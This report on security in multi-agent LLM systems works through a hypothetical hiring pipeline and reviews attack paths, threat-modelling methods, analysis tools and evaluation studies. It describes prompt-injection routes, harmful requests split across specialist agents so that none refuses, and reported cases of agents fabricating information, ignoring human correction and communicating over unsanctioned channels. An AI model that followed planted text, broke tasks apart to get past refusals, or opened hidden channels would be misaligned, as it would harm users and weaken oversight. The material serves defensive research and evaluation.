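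The signal came from three other models that rated each piece of advice. Their ratings could help when the original model made the mistake itself, as it effectively had in the trial. But if the error is in the patient's record and all three models read that record, they may give the false diagnosis a green light. Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve important actions, such as changes to a medication list. For the acid-reflux patient, that approval would do little to catch the error unless the doctor looked at the test results or asked where the specialists' opinion had come from.

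### Finding faults in the agents themselves

Suppose the doctor does notice the error, and the hospital wants to know which agent caused it. Engineers also call this diagnosis, and it can fail for the same reason. An investigator might use a dashboard where each agent labels its work with a source, a confidence level and whether it checked the result. If the summarising agent accepted the added sentence as genuine, it may have labelled it "specialist opinion, high confidence", and the dashboard would then show a reliable source at the step where the error entered.

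The fault points in the September study have a related limitation. Liu, Mehta and colleagues found them by asking the doctor agent for its best diagnosis after every turn and measuring how similar each answer was to the previous one. This method detects changes in the diagnosis, which are useful to know about, but it can't identify which changes are errors. An agent that was misled in its first answer and kept that diagnosis would give almost identical answers and have no fault point, while an agent that corrected a mistake would have one.

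When Sakib and colleagues tested the system without the labeler, the checker compared the false note with the whole record, including the note itself. A false claim of expert agreement then succeeded in 33 to 40% of cases, up from 10%.

An investigator therefore needs some records that the agents did not write. Ordinary software can log which file an agent opened, when, and which account last changed it. Comparing this log with the agent's own report can reveal a false claim, as happened after the false audit on Microsoft's platform, but the log can't show whether the file's contents were true.

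*LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that by the time someone finds the agent that made the first mistake, the false information may have spread, which makes repair harder. In the acid-reflux case, the hospital would have to correct the letter, the summary and any later note that repeated the diagnosis, including notes clinicians had signed.

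## Which methods map dependencies before deployment?

Engineers can find many of the links between participants before deployment, because most of these links follow from what each participant can read, write and do. A hospital that traces a false diagnosis back to a referral letter finds such a link only after the harm has begun.

The basic method is to draw a dependency graph. An engineer first lists the participants (agents, people and outside services), data stores and permissions. The engineer then draws an arrow from A to B wherever A can affect what B holds, decides or does, for instance by sending it a message, writing to a file it reads or giving it a permission. Next, the engineer marks everything that outsiders control and every action that could cause harm. Finally, the engineer lists the possible attack paths, which are all the routes along the arrows from an outsider's input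 to a harmful action.

### Four paths through a hiring system

Suppose the manufacturer adds agents to its hiring pipeline. A parser saves a summary of each résumé in a shared store. A research agent reads the applicant's web page and saves a summary there too. A ranking agent reads the store, ranks the applicants and tells an outreach agent whom to invite. The outreach agent has access to email and also reads the store directly to personalise the invitations.

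Applicants control their résumés and web pages. The harmful action is sending an email, such as one that gives an applicant the company's notes on other applicants. Two routes lead into the store and two lead from the store to the outreach agent, which makes four paths. The table shows which paths each of three possible repairs would close.

| Path to the outreach agent | Check at the store | Hardened ranking agent | Hardened parser |
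|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé → parser → store → ranking agent | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Résumé → parser → store | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Web page → research agent → store → ranking agent | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Web page → research agent → store | Closed | Open | Open |

A fully effective check at the store closes all four paths. Hardening the ranking agent closes only two, because the outreach agent also reads the store directly. Without the graph, the company might well have hardened the ranking agent first, since it judges the applicants and gives the outreach agent its instructions.

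Other repairs would also close all four. The company could harden both the parser and the research agent, or harden the ranking agent and stop the outreach agent from reading the store. It could also check every outgoing email. The best choice depends on which harms the engineer marked. An email check would stop a leak, but planted text could still lift a weak applicant to the top of the ranking. A check at the store protects the ranking too, because every path to the ranking agent passes through the store.

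Real checks let some attacks through. If a check misses one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 20 applications under different names has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. The graph helps the company decide where to put a check, but it doesn't show how well the check will work.

The number of paths also depends on which arrows the engineer draws. For example, if the outreach agent reads applicants' replies to emails, an applicant can write to the agent directly. This fifth path bypasses the store, and an engineer who draws only the intended flow, from application to invitation, will miss it.

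Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. A third source that feeds the store would raise the number from four to six, and a chain of ten stages with two alternatives at each has 1,024 paths. If the outreach agent also saves notes in the store, the graph contains a loop, and the list never ends unless each participant is limited to one appearance per path. In a large system, it is easier to compute which participants an attacker's input can reach, then add a check and recompute.

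### What the established methods add

The four paths show how an attacker's text could travel. Engineers often use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed in 1999, to work out what the text might do at each point. They draw the data flows, mark where data crosses from a less trusted area into a more trusted one, and check every component and flow for six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example in the hiring graph |
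|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A rival publishes a false web page in an applicant's name |
| Tampering (altering data) | An employee with database access edits a summary |
| Repudiation (denying an action that no record proves) | Nobody can show which agent wrote a false summary |
| Information disclosure | The outreach agent emails one applicant's file to another |
| Denial of service | An enormous web page uses up the research agent's budget |
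| Elevation of privilege (gaining authority one lacks) | An applicant gets the outreach agent to send an email for him |

STRIDE works well for finding threats unrelated to language models, such as the employee with database access. It works less well for finding problems that arise from a chain of legitimate steps. When an applicant puts misleading text in his own résumé, he isn't impersonating anyone, and the parser saves the text unchanged. An engineer who checks one component at a time may approve them all, because the problem becomes visible only when someone traces the text all the way to the email.

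Newer versions adapt the checklist to agents. ASTRIDE, from 2025, adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published the same year, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists the threats to each.

Chu also divides agent systems into layers, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. In the hiring graph, a filter on incoming résumés would not detect the employee's edit to the database. But most of the attacks in the earlier experiments cross several layers, so the defender has more than one chance to notice them.

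An attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from a single harm and works backwards. The outreach agent can send an applicant the notes on his rivals only if the applicant's text reaches the agent, the agent acts on it, and the agent can read the notes. Removing the agent's access to notes on other applicants would therefore prevent this leak on every path, a repair that the list of paths does not show.

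Engineers can also assign probabilities to the steps in a tree. Suppose the parser keeps planted text in its summary 80% of the time, and the outreach agent acts on text in a summary 20% of the time. The direct path from the résumé then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of attempts. Suppose also that the ranking agent turns planted text into an instruction 30% of the time, and the outreach agent follows the ranking agent's instructions 60% of the time. The longer path then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 14.4% of attempts, almost as often as the direct path, because the outreach agent is three times as likely to act on the ranking agent's instructions as on text in a summary.

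An attack that uses both paths in one résumé succeeds 27.5% of the time if the agents' responses are independent. Making the ranking agent immune would reduce that to 16%. These probabilities are invented, and a company seldom knows the real ones before deployment, so a tree is more useful for comparing repairs than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

An attack tree covers one harm and repeats any step that several routes share. An attack graph merges the shared steps and can cover many harms together. Software can build one from a list of facts, such as "the outreach agent reads the store", and general rules, such as "whoever writes to a store can influence whoever reads it". The software finds every path that follows from the facts and rules, including ones that no engineer had thought of, but it can't find a path that depends on a missing fact.

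These methods are all used to find ways an attacker could get into a system. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT to study accidents, examines how people and machines keep a system safe and how that control can fail. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as rejecting a good engineer or leaking personal data. Next, the analyst draws who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then considers four ways a control action can go wrong.

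Suppose a recruiter has to approve the shortlist and can suspend the outreach agent. The recruiter might fail to suspend the agent when it starts leaking data, or approve a shortlist that planted text has distorted. The recruiter might also act only after the emails have gone out, or end the suspension before anyone has cleaned the store.

The analyst looks for the causes of each failure. One notable cause here is that the recruiter judges the shortlist by reading the summaries in the store, so the planted text also reaches the person who is supposed to catch it. The four paths don't include this problem because the recruiter isn't on any of them. STPA can also uncover harm that involves no attacker. But it takes a lot of expert time and doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. Its standard form leaves out attackers, although a security version, STPA-Sec, includes them.

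The gaps that Nguyen and colleagues found in existing security frameworks suggest that none of these methods guarantees a complete list. A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Recovering the graph from source code

A drawing of a program's dependencies goes out of date whenever someone changes the program. Two research tools from 2026 therefore recover them from the source code without running it, a technique called static analysis.

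Ordinary analysis tools miss many links between agents. In conventional code, one function calls another by name, and a tool can follow the call. In an agent framework, a developer may instead add the outreach agent to a list of colleagues to whom the ranking agent can hand work. The framework then handles the handoff without a direct call in the developer's code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from July that recognises 143 such constructs in five frameworks.

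AgentFlow records three kinds of link: which model, instructions, tools and memory belong to each agent, which agents can pass control to which others, and where information can flow. If one agent writes to a memory and another reads it, AgentFlow links them even if they never exchange a message. In the paper's example, a research agent can hand work to an agent with email access, and the two also share a memory. In the hiring graph, information can likewise reach the outreach agent through another agent or through the store.

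AgentFlow's result is more useful than an inventory because it includes the links between components. In a test on 100 projects, AgentFlow completed 98 and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links, while one existing scanner listed 3,615 components but no links. A company needs the links to work out whose text can reach an agent with email access, since an inventory shows only that the company has such an agent.

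Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public projects. In 238 of them (4.4%), it reported a path by which text in an agent's prompt could influence a sensitive action, and in 129 of those the action was sending something outside. The researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real risks. AgentFlow was better at finding paths than at judging their danger, since in 25 of the other 27 reports the path existed but led to something less dangerous, such as a read-only database query.

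A further check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow found nine missed risks. The total number missed may be large, because more than 95% of the projects received no report. The misses came mainly from developers' own wrappers around tools and from links that a program creates as it runs. AgentFlow also works only on Python programs.

#### AgentSecGraph

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a four-step method that starts at the other end of the path, with the action that could do harm.

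1. It searches the code for sensitive operations in 12 categories, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email.
2. It translates each framework's way of declaring tools into a common format, so that it can tell values supplied by an agent from ordinary variables.
3. It traces backwards from each operation through nearby lines of code to see whether such a value could influence it.
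4. It records signs of protection, such as a list of permitted commands, and places where data from a less trusted source reaches a more powerful function.

The output is a small graph for each operation. Cui illustrates the benefit with three tools that run a command. One uses the agent's input directly, another replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted commands. A scanner that searched only for the command would treat all three alike. In the hiring system, AgentSecGraph could help an engineer see whether an agent can choose an email's recipient and whether the code restricts that choice.

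The test set contained 67 public projects with 37,542 source files. In 51 minutes on a laptop, the tool found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found a possible link from an outside or agent-supplied value to 41% of them, and signs of protection for 13%. For the 164 operations that send a message or email, the figures were 43% and 20%.

These figures don't measure accuracy. Cui reports neither precision, the share of the tool's findings that are correct, nor recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Independent reviewers had not finished labelling the 344 operations available for measuring these. The tool also produced a graph for every operation it found, but that doesn't show that the graphs are correct.

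The paper's most prominent figure, 91.1%, is the share of facts that AgentSecGraph's output preserved across nine cases in two projects. Each case had five facts to preserve: the operation, its effect, the link to a source, the crossing between trust levels, and whether there was protection. AgentSecGraph's output contained 41 of the 45 facts. A view with only the operation contained nine (20%), and a simpler graph contained 18 (40%). Those two scores were fixed by design, because the first view was built to hold one fact per case and the second to hold two. The comparison therefore shows that a fuller record holds more information, but it provides little evidence of how often the tool recovers that information correctly in new code.

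Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 projects. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. Existing protections or limits on use made the other 20 acceptable under the conditions tested. Cui didn't choose these cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are in general, but they suggest that a company shouldn't treat every link to a sensitive operation as a defect.

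AgentSecGraph's main limitation is that it follows values only within a small part of a program. It might find that the outreach agent's email tool accepts text from the agent, but it couldn't trace that text back through the store to a résumé. It also analyzes JavaScript and TypeScript less well than Python, and it can miss tools that a program registers as it runs. It recovered no information about privileges in any of the 67 projects.

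The two tools complement each other because AgentFlow is better at finding dependencies between agents, while AgentSecGraph is better at examining what surrounds each dangerous action. Neither would detect that an administrator had given the outreach agent access to every company mailbox if that permission existed only in the mail system's settings.

### What if the other party's agents are unknown?

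Source code can't show how agents will behave together, and a company rarely has the code for anyone else's agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on these problems with government support. One of them, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), starts from the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and covers the simpler case, in which one organisation controls every agent.

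The 2025 guidance describes six ways such a system can fail. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, and agents can misunderstand one another, go along with a mistaken majority, or misjudge what other agents know. They can also pursue conflicting aims, or share a weakness because they run on similar models. Reid and colleagues concentrate on unreliable agents rather than attackers, but an attacker can exploit most of these failures.

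The hiring graph should also include weaknesses that agents share, even when no data flows between the agents. If the parser, the ranking agent and the outreach agent all run on the same model, an engineer can add the model as another participant, with an arrow to each agent. Using different models may help less than expected. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

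The 2025 guidance recommends testing in stages. A company might begin with a simulation, then look at data from real use, exposing the system to more serious consequences only as the evidence improves. No single test is reliable enough, so Reid and colleagues advise combining simulations with observations, comparisons against a baseline and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The guidance covers how to identify and analyse failures, but leaves each organisation to decide how much harm those failures would do and whether to accept the risk.

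The report commissioned by the Australian industry department and published on 10 August 2026 extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. The hiring examples in the table are illustrations.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Hiring example | What the employer can test beforehand |
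|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The hiring graph, with only the company's agents | The complete system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Recruitment agencies' agents submit candidates through a shared platform | The complete system, if the agencies take part |
| Open environment | No common authority | Any applicant's agent can write to the outreach agent | Its own agents, against simulated or hostile counterparts |

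A system can change tier without any change to its code. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it controls every agent because it built the system to deal with people. If a customer or supplier uses an agent, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control. The same would happen to the hiring system once applicants let agents answer its emails.

In the federated tier, participants can jointly map which data passes between organisations, and each can check those flows against its own legal duties. Even a complete map may not show that two organisations interpret the same data differently. For example, two companies can exchange a field called "authorised" in the correct format while one takes it to mean that a manager has approved the candidate and the other that the candidate has agreed to share his data. The report therefore recommends agreeing on what such terms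 mean and testing the agents together in a shared environment.

A company can analyse its own side even when the other agents are unknown. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An engineer can represent the unknown agent on a dependency graph as a single outsider who may send anything. The four hiring paths depend on the company's own arrows and permissions, so they stay the same whether a person, an honest agent or a hostile agent wrote the web page. The company can therefore work out the worst an outsider could achieve, but not how likely that is.

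The company can also build stand-ins for the missing agents, for instance from copies of its own agent. This may expose misunderstandings and endless exchanges, but the results depend on how closely the stand-ins resemble the agents it later encounters. Red teaming depends less on guessing how those agents will behave. Testers can play a hostile counterpart, or they can replace the company's own model and try to get around the limits on its tools. The second exercise shows what an attacker could do with complete control of the outreach agent's decisions.

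No advance test can prove that an unknown agent lacks a dangerous ability. A single example can show that an agent is able to deceive, but an agent that behaves honestly in a test may still deceive when it has more to gain. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of competitors, then six months later faces dozens with new strategies.

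Some failures are also invisible to any single company. For example, sellers' agents might all settle on high prices without exchanging a message, and each company's own graph would look normal. The report's accounts of leaks and mistaken agreement draw on experiments, but much of what it describes for open environments, such as agents gradually taking control of the registries they depend on, is still theoretical.

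### Channels that nobody designed

The main limit of all these methods is that they map a system's design, so they miss channels between agents that nobody planned. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for the 2026 report and found none that had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions. But employees' separate assistants could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

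A known channel can also carry influence in unexpected ways. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, according to the 2026 report, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An engineer mapping dependencies would have included the shared files, but probably would not have expected an empty file to mislead the agents.

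Agents can also gain channels after deployment. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot through that connection. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board.

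Engineers can reduce the problem by drawing arrows based on the agents' permissions rather than their expected behavior. Two agents that can read from and write to the same folder are connected, even if nobody expects them to communicate through it. This method produces many arrows that the agents may never use. It also misses channels that depend on unknown software flaws or that agents create later, so engineers have to look for those in the running system. When they find one, they can add it to the graph and check whether it gives an outsider a new path to a harmful action.

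## How can a running system be tested for hidden dependencies?

A dependency graph shows how an attacker's text could travel through a system, but not whether it does. To find out, an engineer has to attack the running system and see what changes when a link is removed.

### Removing one link

In the hiring system, the outreach agent reads the store of applicant summaries and takes instructions from the ranking agent. Suppose planted text in a résumé sometimes gets the outreach agent to email an applicant the notes on his rivals, and the company suspects that the agent's direct link to the store is the cause. A relation-removal test has five steps.

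1. Fix the planted text, the models, their settings and the task, and decide what counts as a success. Here it is an email that contains notes on another applicant.
2. Run the attack many times with the link in place.
3. Cut the link and run the same attack equally often. The outreach agent gets a neutral stand-in for the summaries, such as a name and a job title, so that it can still write invitations.
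4. Compare the two success rates and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.
5. Check that the system still does its ordinary work. If the outreach agent has stopped sending email altogether, the leak will disappear for a reason that has little to do with the attack.

Repetition matters because a model may respond differently to the same input. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

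| Invented result | With the link | Without the link | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link matters | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 18 points (10 to 26) |
| Removing it changes nothing | 60 of 200 (30%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | 1 point (−8 to 10) |
| Too few runs to tell | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 points (−4 to 44) |

In the first case, the link makes the attack more likely to succeed, but there must be another route, because the attack still works 12% of the time without the link. The third case proves less, even though the difference is larger.

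The second case has two possible explanations. The direct link may play no part in the leak, or the attack may have two routes, each sufficient for the leak. To tell these apart, the engineer has to cut both links at the same time. If the success rate then drops to 2%, either route is sufficient, and the company would gain almost nothing by repairing only one.

The same test can reveal a channel missing from the graph. If the engineer cuts every known link between the parser and the outreach agent and the attack still gets through, something else connects them, perhaps a shared calendar or a cache.

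#### When removing the link removes the question

This test suits three of the four roles that interaction can play, those in which the harm still makes sense without the link. It doesn't suit the fourth, collusion, such as two suppliers' agents keeping prices high together.

In such cases, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the relation and varying something about it. The purchasing department could simulate a market with both suppliers and the same costs, then compare prices when the suppliers' agents can write to each other freely with prices when they can only submit bids. If prices fall without the messages, the messages were helping to keep them high. If prices stay high, the agents may be coordinating through the bids themselves, or they may bid alike because they run on the same model. Repeating the test with two different models would help distinguish these explanations.

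To test for an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, the tester also needs to try each piece alone and then all of them together, as the study *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* did.

### Thirteen designs compared

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, April 2026) compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent designs. The attacker was a user who openly asked for something harmful, with no planted documents or hostile agents inside the system.

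The researchers adapted three existing sets of harmful tasks. BrowserART has 100 tasks in a web browser, such as sending a phishing email. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code, and OS-Harm, as used here, has 44 tasks on a desktop computer. Each set came with 42 or 50 harmless tasks to measure ordinary performance.

They varied three things:

- **Roles.** An orchestrator passed work either to one general executor or to two, three or four specialists. In the browser, for example, one specialist could only click and another could only fill in forms.
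- **Communication.** Four specialists worked in a star, where everything goes through the orchestrator, in a chain with a fixed order, or in a mesh, where any agent can hand work to any other.
- **Memory.** Agents saw only their own private state, or also their own earlier reasoning, or the actions and reasoning of all agents.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, the main model, completed the harmful task.

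| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general goal | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | 3% | 25% | 2% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
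| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| Star of four, own reasoning visible | 32% | 21% | 14% |
| Star of four, shared memory | 33% | 24% | 9% |
| Mesh of four, own reasoning visible | 11% | 19% | 16% |
| Mesh of four, shared memory | 8% | 15% | 18% |

The multi-agent designs did worse than the single agent in 27 of the table's 36 comparisons, better in seven and equally well in two. They were always worse on code. In the browser, the three designs with one executor were safer than the single agent. The mesh was also safer, except when its agents could see their own earlier reasoning.

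Hagag and colleagues attribute the star's poor results in the browser to how little each specialist could see. The single agent refused a request to send a phishing email. In the star, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the recipient, the subject and the body, and another to click "send". Each specialist started with only its own instruction in context, so none of them saw the whole request. Agents in a mesh see the goal, and any of them can refuse.

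On coding tasks, the chain was the most dangerous design. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn, and a harmful request seems to have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The single agent refused 84% of the tasks at the planning stage, while the chain refused only 8%. Later agents in the chain refused another 26%.

The paper reports that, among designs with similar or better ordinary performance, the browser star with two specialists raised the attack success rate the most, by a factor of 3.8. But its own figures show a larger increase for the chain, which completed 68 of the 160 malicious coding tasks, 4.5 times the single agent's 15. The chain performed about as well as the single agent on the harmless tasks, completing 28 of 50 against 29.

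Many of the smaller differences may be chance. On the desktop, 5% is two tasks and 18% is eight. The safer results in the browser are also uncertain, since most of them are counts of two to seven tasks out of 100. Scoring errors add some uncertainty too. After correcting the errors they had found, the researchers rechecked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the automatic score in 7% of them. They corrected those as well, but the logs they didn't recheck may contain errors at a similar rate.

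The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. In the browser, the highest completion rate for harmful tasks was 3% for GPT-5.4, 5% for GPT-5-mini and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 stayed at or near zero on code, but on the desktop it completed 11% of the harmful tasks (five tasks) alone, 16% with an orchestrator and one executor, and 7% (three tasks) with four specialists in a star or a mesh. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini on the desktop, and only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on code.

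Ordinary performance gave no warning. The browser stars with specialists completed 95 to 98% of the harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a company that tested only for usefulness would have picked one of the riskier designs. (The desktop tasks say nothing about this for GPT-4o, which failed nearly all the harmless ones in every design.)

This is only partly a relation-removal test, because moving from one agent to a star changes the tools, the context and the number of model calls all at once. The memory comparisons come closest, because they keep the roles and connections fixed, and their effects were mostly small. With shared memory, the star succeeded on 38 of 160 code tasks, up from 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. None of the agents had safety instructions or a monitor, so the figures describe unprotected designs, and they may not apply to planted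 documents.

### Following the attacker's text

Cutting links one at a time is slow in a large system. Tracing is quicker because it follows the attacker's material through a single run, which helps the tester choose which links to cut. The tester tags an input, then looks for the tag in every message, stored note and action that follows.

The simplest tag is a unique code inside the planted text. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) used such a code in 950 runs in March and April. In one set-up, a first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. Wang recorded whether the code appeared in the page the first agent read, in the saved summary, in what the second agent read, and in an outgoing message.

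The code got all the way through in all 16 runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, and in 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini. In 40 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never reached the saved summary. A tester who looked only at the final message would have recorded 0% for the Claude systems without learning that the first agent had stopped the attack. This matters if the company later gives the summarising job to a cheaper model.

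The tests also show that an attack's success can depend heavily on where its text enters the system. DeepSeek Chat resisted all 24 attacks that were already in memory when the run began, but none of the eight that arrived in a tool's response. Testing only one of these channels would have given a misleading picture of how vulnerable the model is.

Testing with a code can miss successful attacks because the model may leave the code out. Wang counted an attack as successful only if the code appeared in an outgoing message, so an agent that obeyed the attacker but dropped the code would have counted as safe.

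#### What paraphrase removes

A system can attach a label to text, such as "from an outsider" or "confidential", instead of hiding a code in it. Ordinary software can copy the label along with the data, but a model that rewrites the text may drop the label, just as an agent relaying a message may drop the sender's name.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines semantic laundering as rewriting that preserves a text's meaning but removes at least one of the restrictions attached to it. Formally, if *T*(*t*) is the set of restrictions on a text *t*, and *φ* is a rewriting of it, then *T*(*φ*(*t*)) is a proper subset of *T*(*t*). In the paper's example, a note about a bug in "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project" and then a remark about better login security. A filter that looks for the word "Titan" finds it only in the first version.

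The safe alternative is to treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that this could block much of an agent's useful work. Every résumé comes from an outsider, so the hiring system would have to treat every shortlist as untrusted.

A web page may persuade an agent to use a different tool without any of the page's words appearing in the call to that tool. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) describe NeuroTaint, a tool they built to trace such influence. It records a run as a graph, keeps the links when an agent saves something and reads it days later, and compares meanings as well as words. If it finds no trace of the source in an action, it replaces the source with neutral text and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have acted that way.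 This is a small relation-removal test, except that the model's prediction takes the place of rerunning the agent.

The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action.

| How the source influenced the action | Flows found |
|---|---|
| An exact marker survived | 15 of 15 |
| Some of the original wording survived | 45 of 45 |
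| Pieces of the text were scattered through the result | 15 of 15 |
| Only the meaning survived | 75 of 85 |
| Only the decision changed | 37 of 40 |

FIDES, an earlier tool that mainly checks whether a path from source to action exists, found 108 of the 200 flows and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint found 187 and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the flows it missed came after repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory.

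NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios, a rate of 8%. If only one run in 100 contained a real flow, about nine alarms in ten would be false. Hiring software has the same problem when injections are rare. NeuroTaint might do better in practice, because the researchers designed some of the harmless scenarios to be confusing. It works only after the run is over, so it can be used to explain a leak but not to stop one.

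The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a growing set of tools that track where information comes from and whether it may influence a sensitive action. Even a complete trace shows only the route that the text took. To find out whether the action would have happened anyway, testers need to replay the run without the suspected source.

### People and programs as attackers

All these tests need an attack, and a weak one can make a dangerous link look harmless. The tester can ask people to invent attacks, which is the usual form of red teaming, or have a program search for them.

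People no longer consistently outperform automated attack methods, as they did in October 2025 according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described an OpenAI model that learns to attack by playing against models that learn to resist. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded far more often than the human competitors had. Even GPT-5.5, without special training or any chance to practise on the target, roughly matched the human competitors.

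Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, reached a similar result at Google DeepMind in November. Attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But teams of attacking agents that shared notes and saw one another's best attempts could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust. The teams' success depended heavily on how capable the attacking model was. The comparison is a little unfair to people because the competition attacks were replayed, and a person who could adapt to the new model might do better.

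People tend to miss attacks that take hundreds of small revisions to find. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks against GPT-5.6, essentially none worked, while GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker it hadn't trained against might succeed more often.

A different weakness of automated search is that it can settle on one trick that works and stop exploring. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and they got more variety by using many defenders. The study that turned Wikipedia articles into odd negotiating strategies dealt with the same problem by giving the model unfamiliar material.

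A search also covers only the scenario it is given. GPT-Red could normally change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the target's next step after it read the planted text. Neither set-up could have found the attack on Microsoft's platform in which an intermediary agent coaxed private information out of another agent over five messages. This is a serious gap in testing for hidden dependencies, because the harm may appear several agents later. A company could have people work out who might influence whom, and then have a program search for the wording that works at each point.

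### What 44 evaluations left out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Most of these works can't show whether the interaction between agents caused the measured harm.

In 21 of the works, at least one attack could also have been tried on a single agent, but only six made that comparison. Another comparison keeps several agents and varies the relation between them. It was appropriate in 36 works, and 12 made it. (Some works belong to both groups.) The others often compared something else, such as the system with and without a defence.

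Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but their results are hard to compare because they counted different events. Suppose a tester attacks a team of five agents 100 times, misleads exactly one agent in 60 of the runs, and extracts confidential data in 15. The success rate is 60% if it counts runs in which any agent was misled, 12% if it counts misled agents (60 of 500), and 15% if it counts runs that leaked data. Yang and colleagues suggest putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run" or "per-agent" success rate.

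Twenty of the works recorded complete traces, but only one turned them into an explicit graph of which events depended on which. The traces from the other nineteen may show that one agent read a malicious note and another later sent an email, without showing that the note led to the email.

Results also tend to be specific to the design that produced them. Although 39 works compared two or more conditions, their tasks, attack formats and scoring programs differ, so moving a test to another system usually means writing an adapter. Only 18 works gave the exact number of agents. A company can rarely look up the risk for its own design, and the results of Hagag and colleagues suggest that it shouldn't infer that risk from a similar design.

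The largest gap in the research is on open systems. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents was fixed before the run began. The other two let agents create new ones, but under a single administrator. The works therefore provide almost no evidence on how a stranger's agent gains admission, builds trust and loses access. A purchasing department faces this problem when suppliers send their own agents.

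### Reading an attack success rate

A published attack success rate applies to one attacker, one entry point and one number of attempts. VentureBeat cites results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

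A deployer can't calculate the success rate after many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The real figure rose much more slowly, presumably because some targets were easy to attack and others very hard. A company therefore can't learn much from an average rate about the particular task it cares about.

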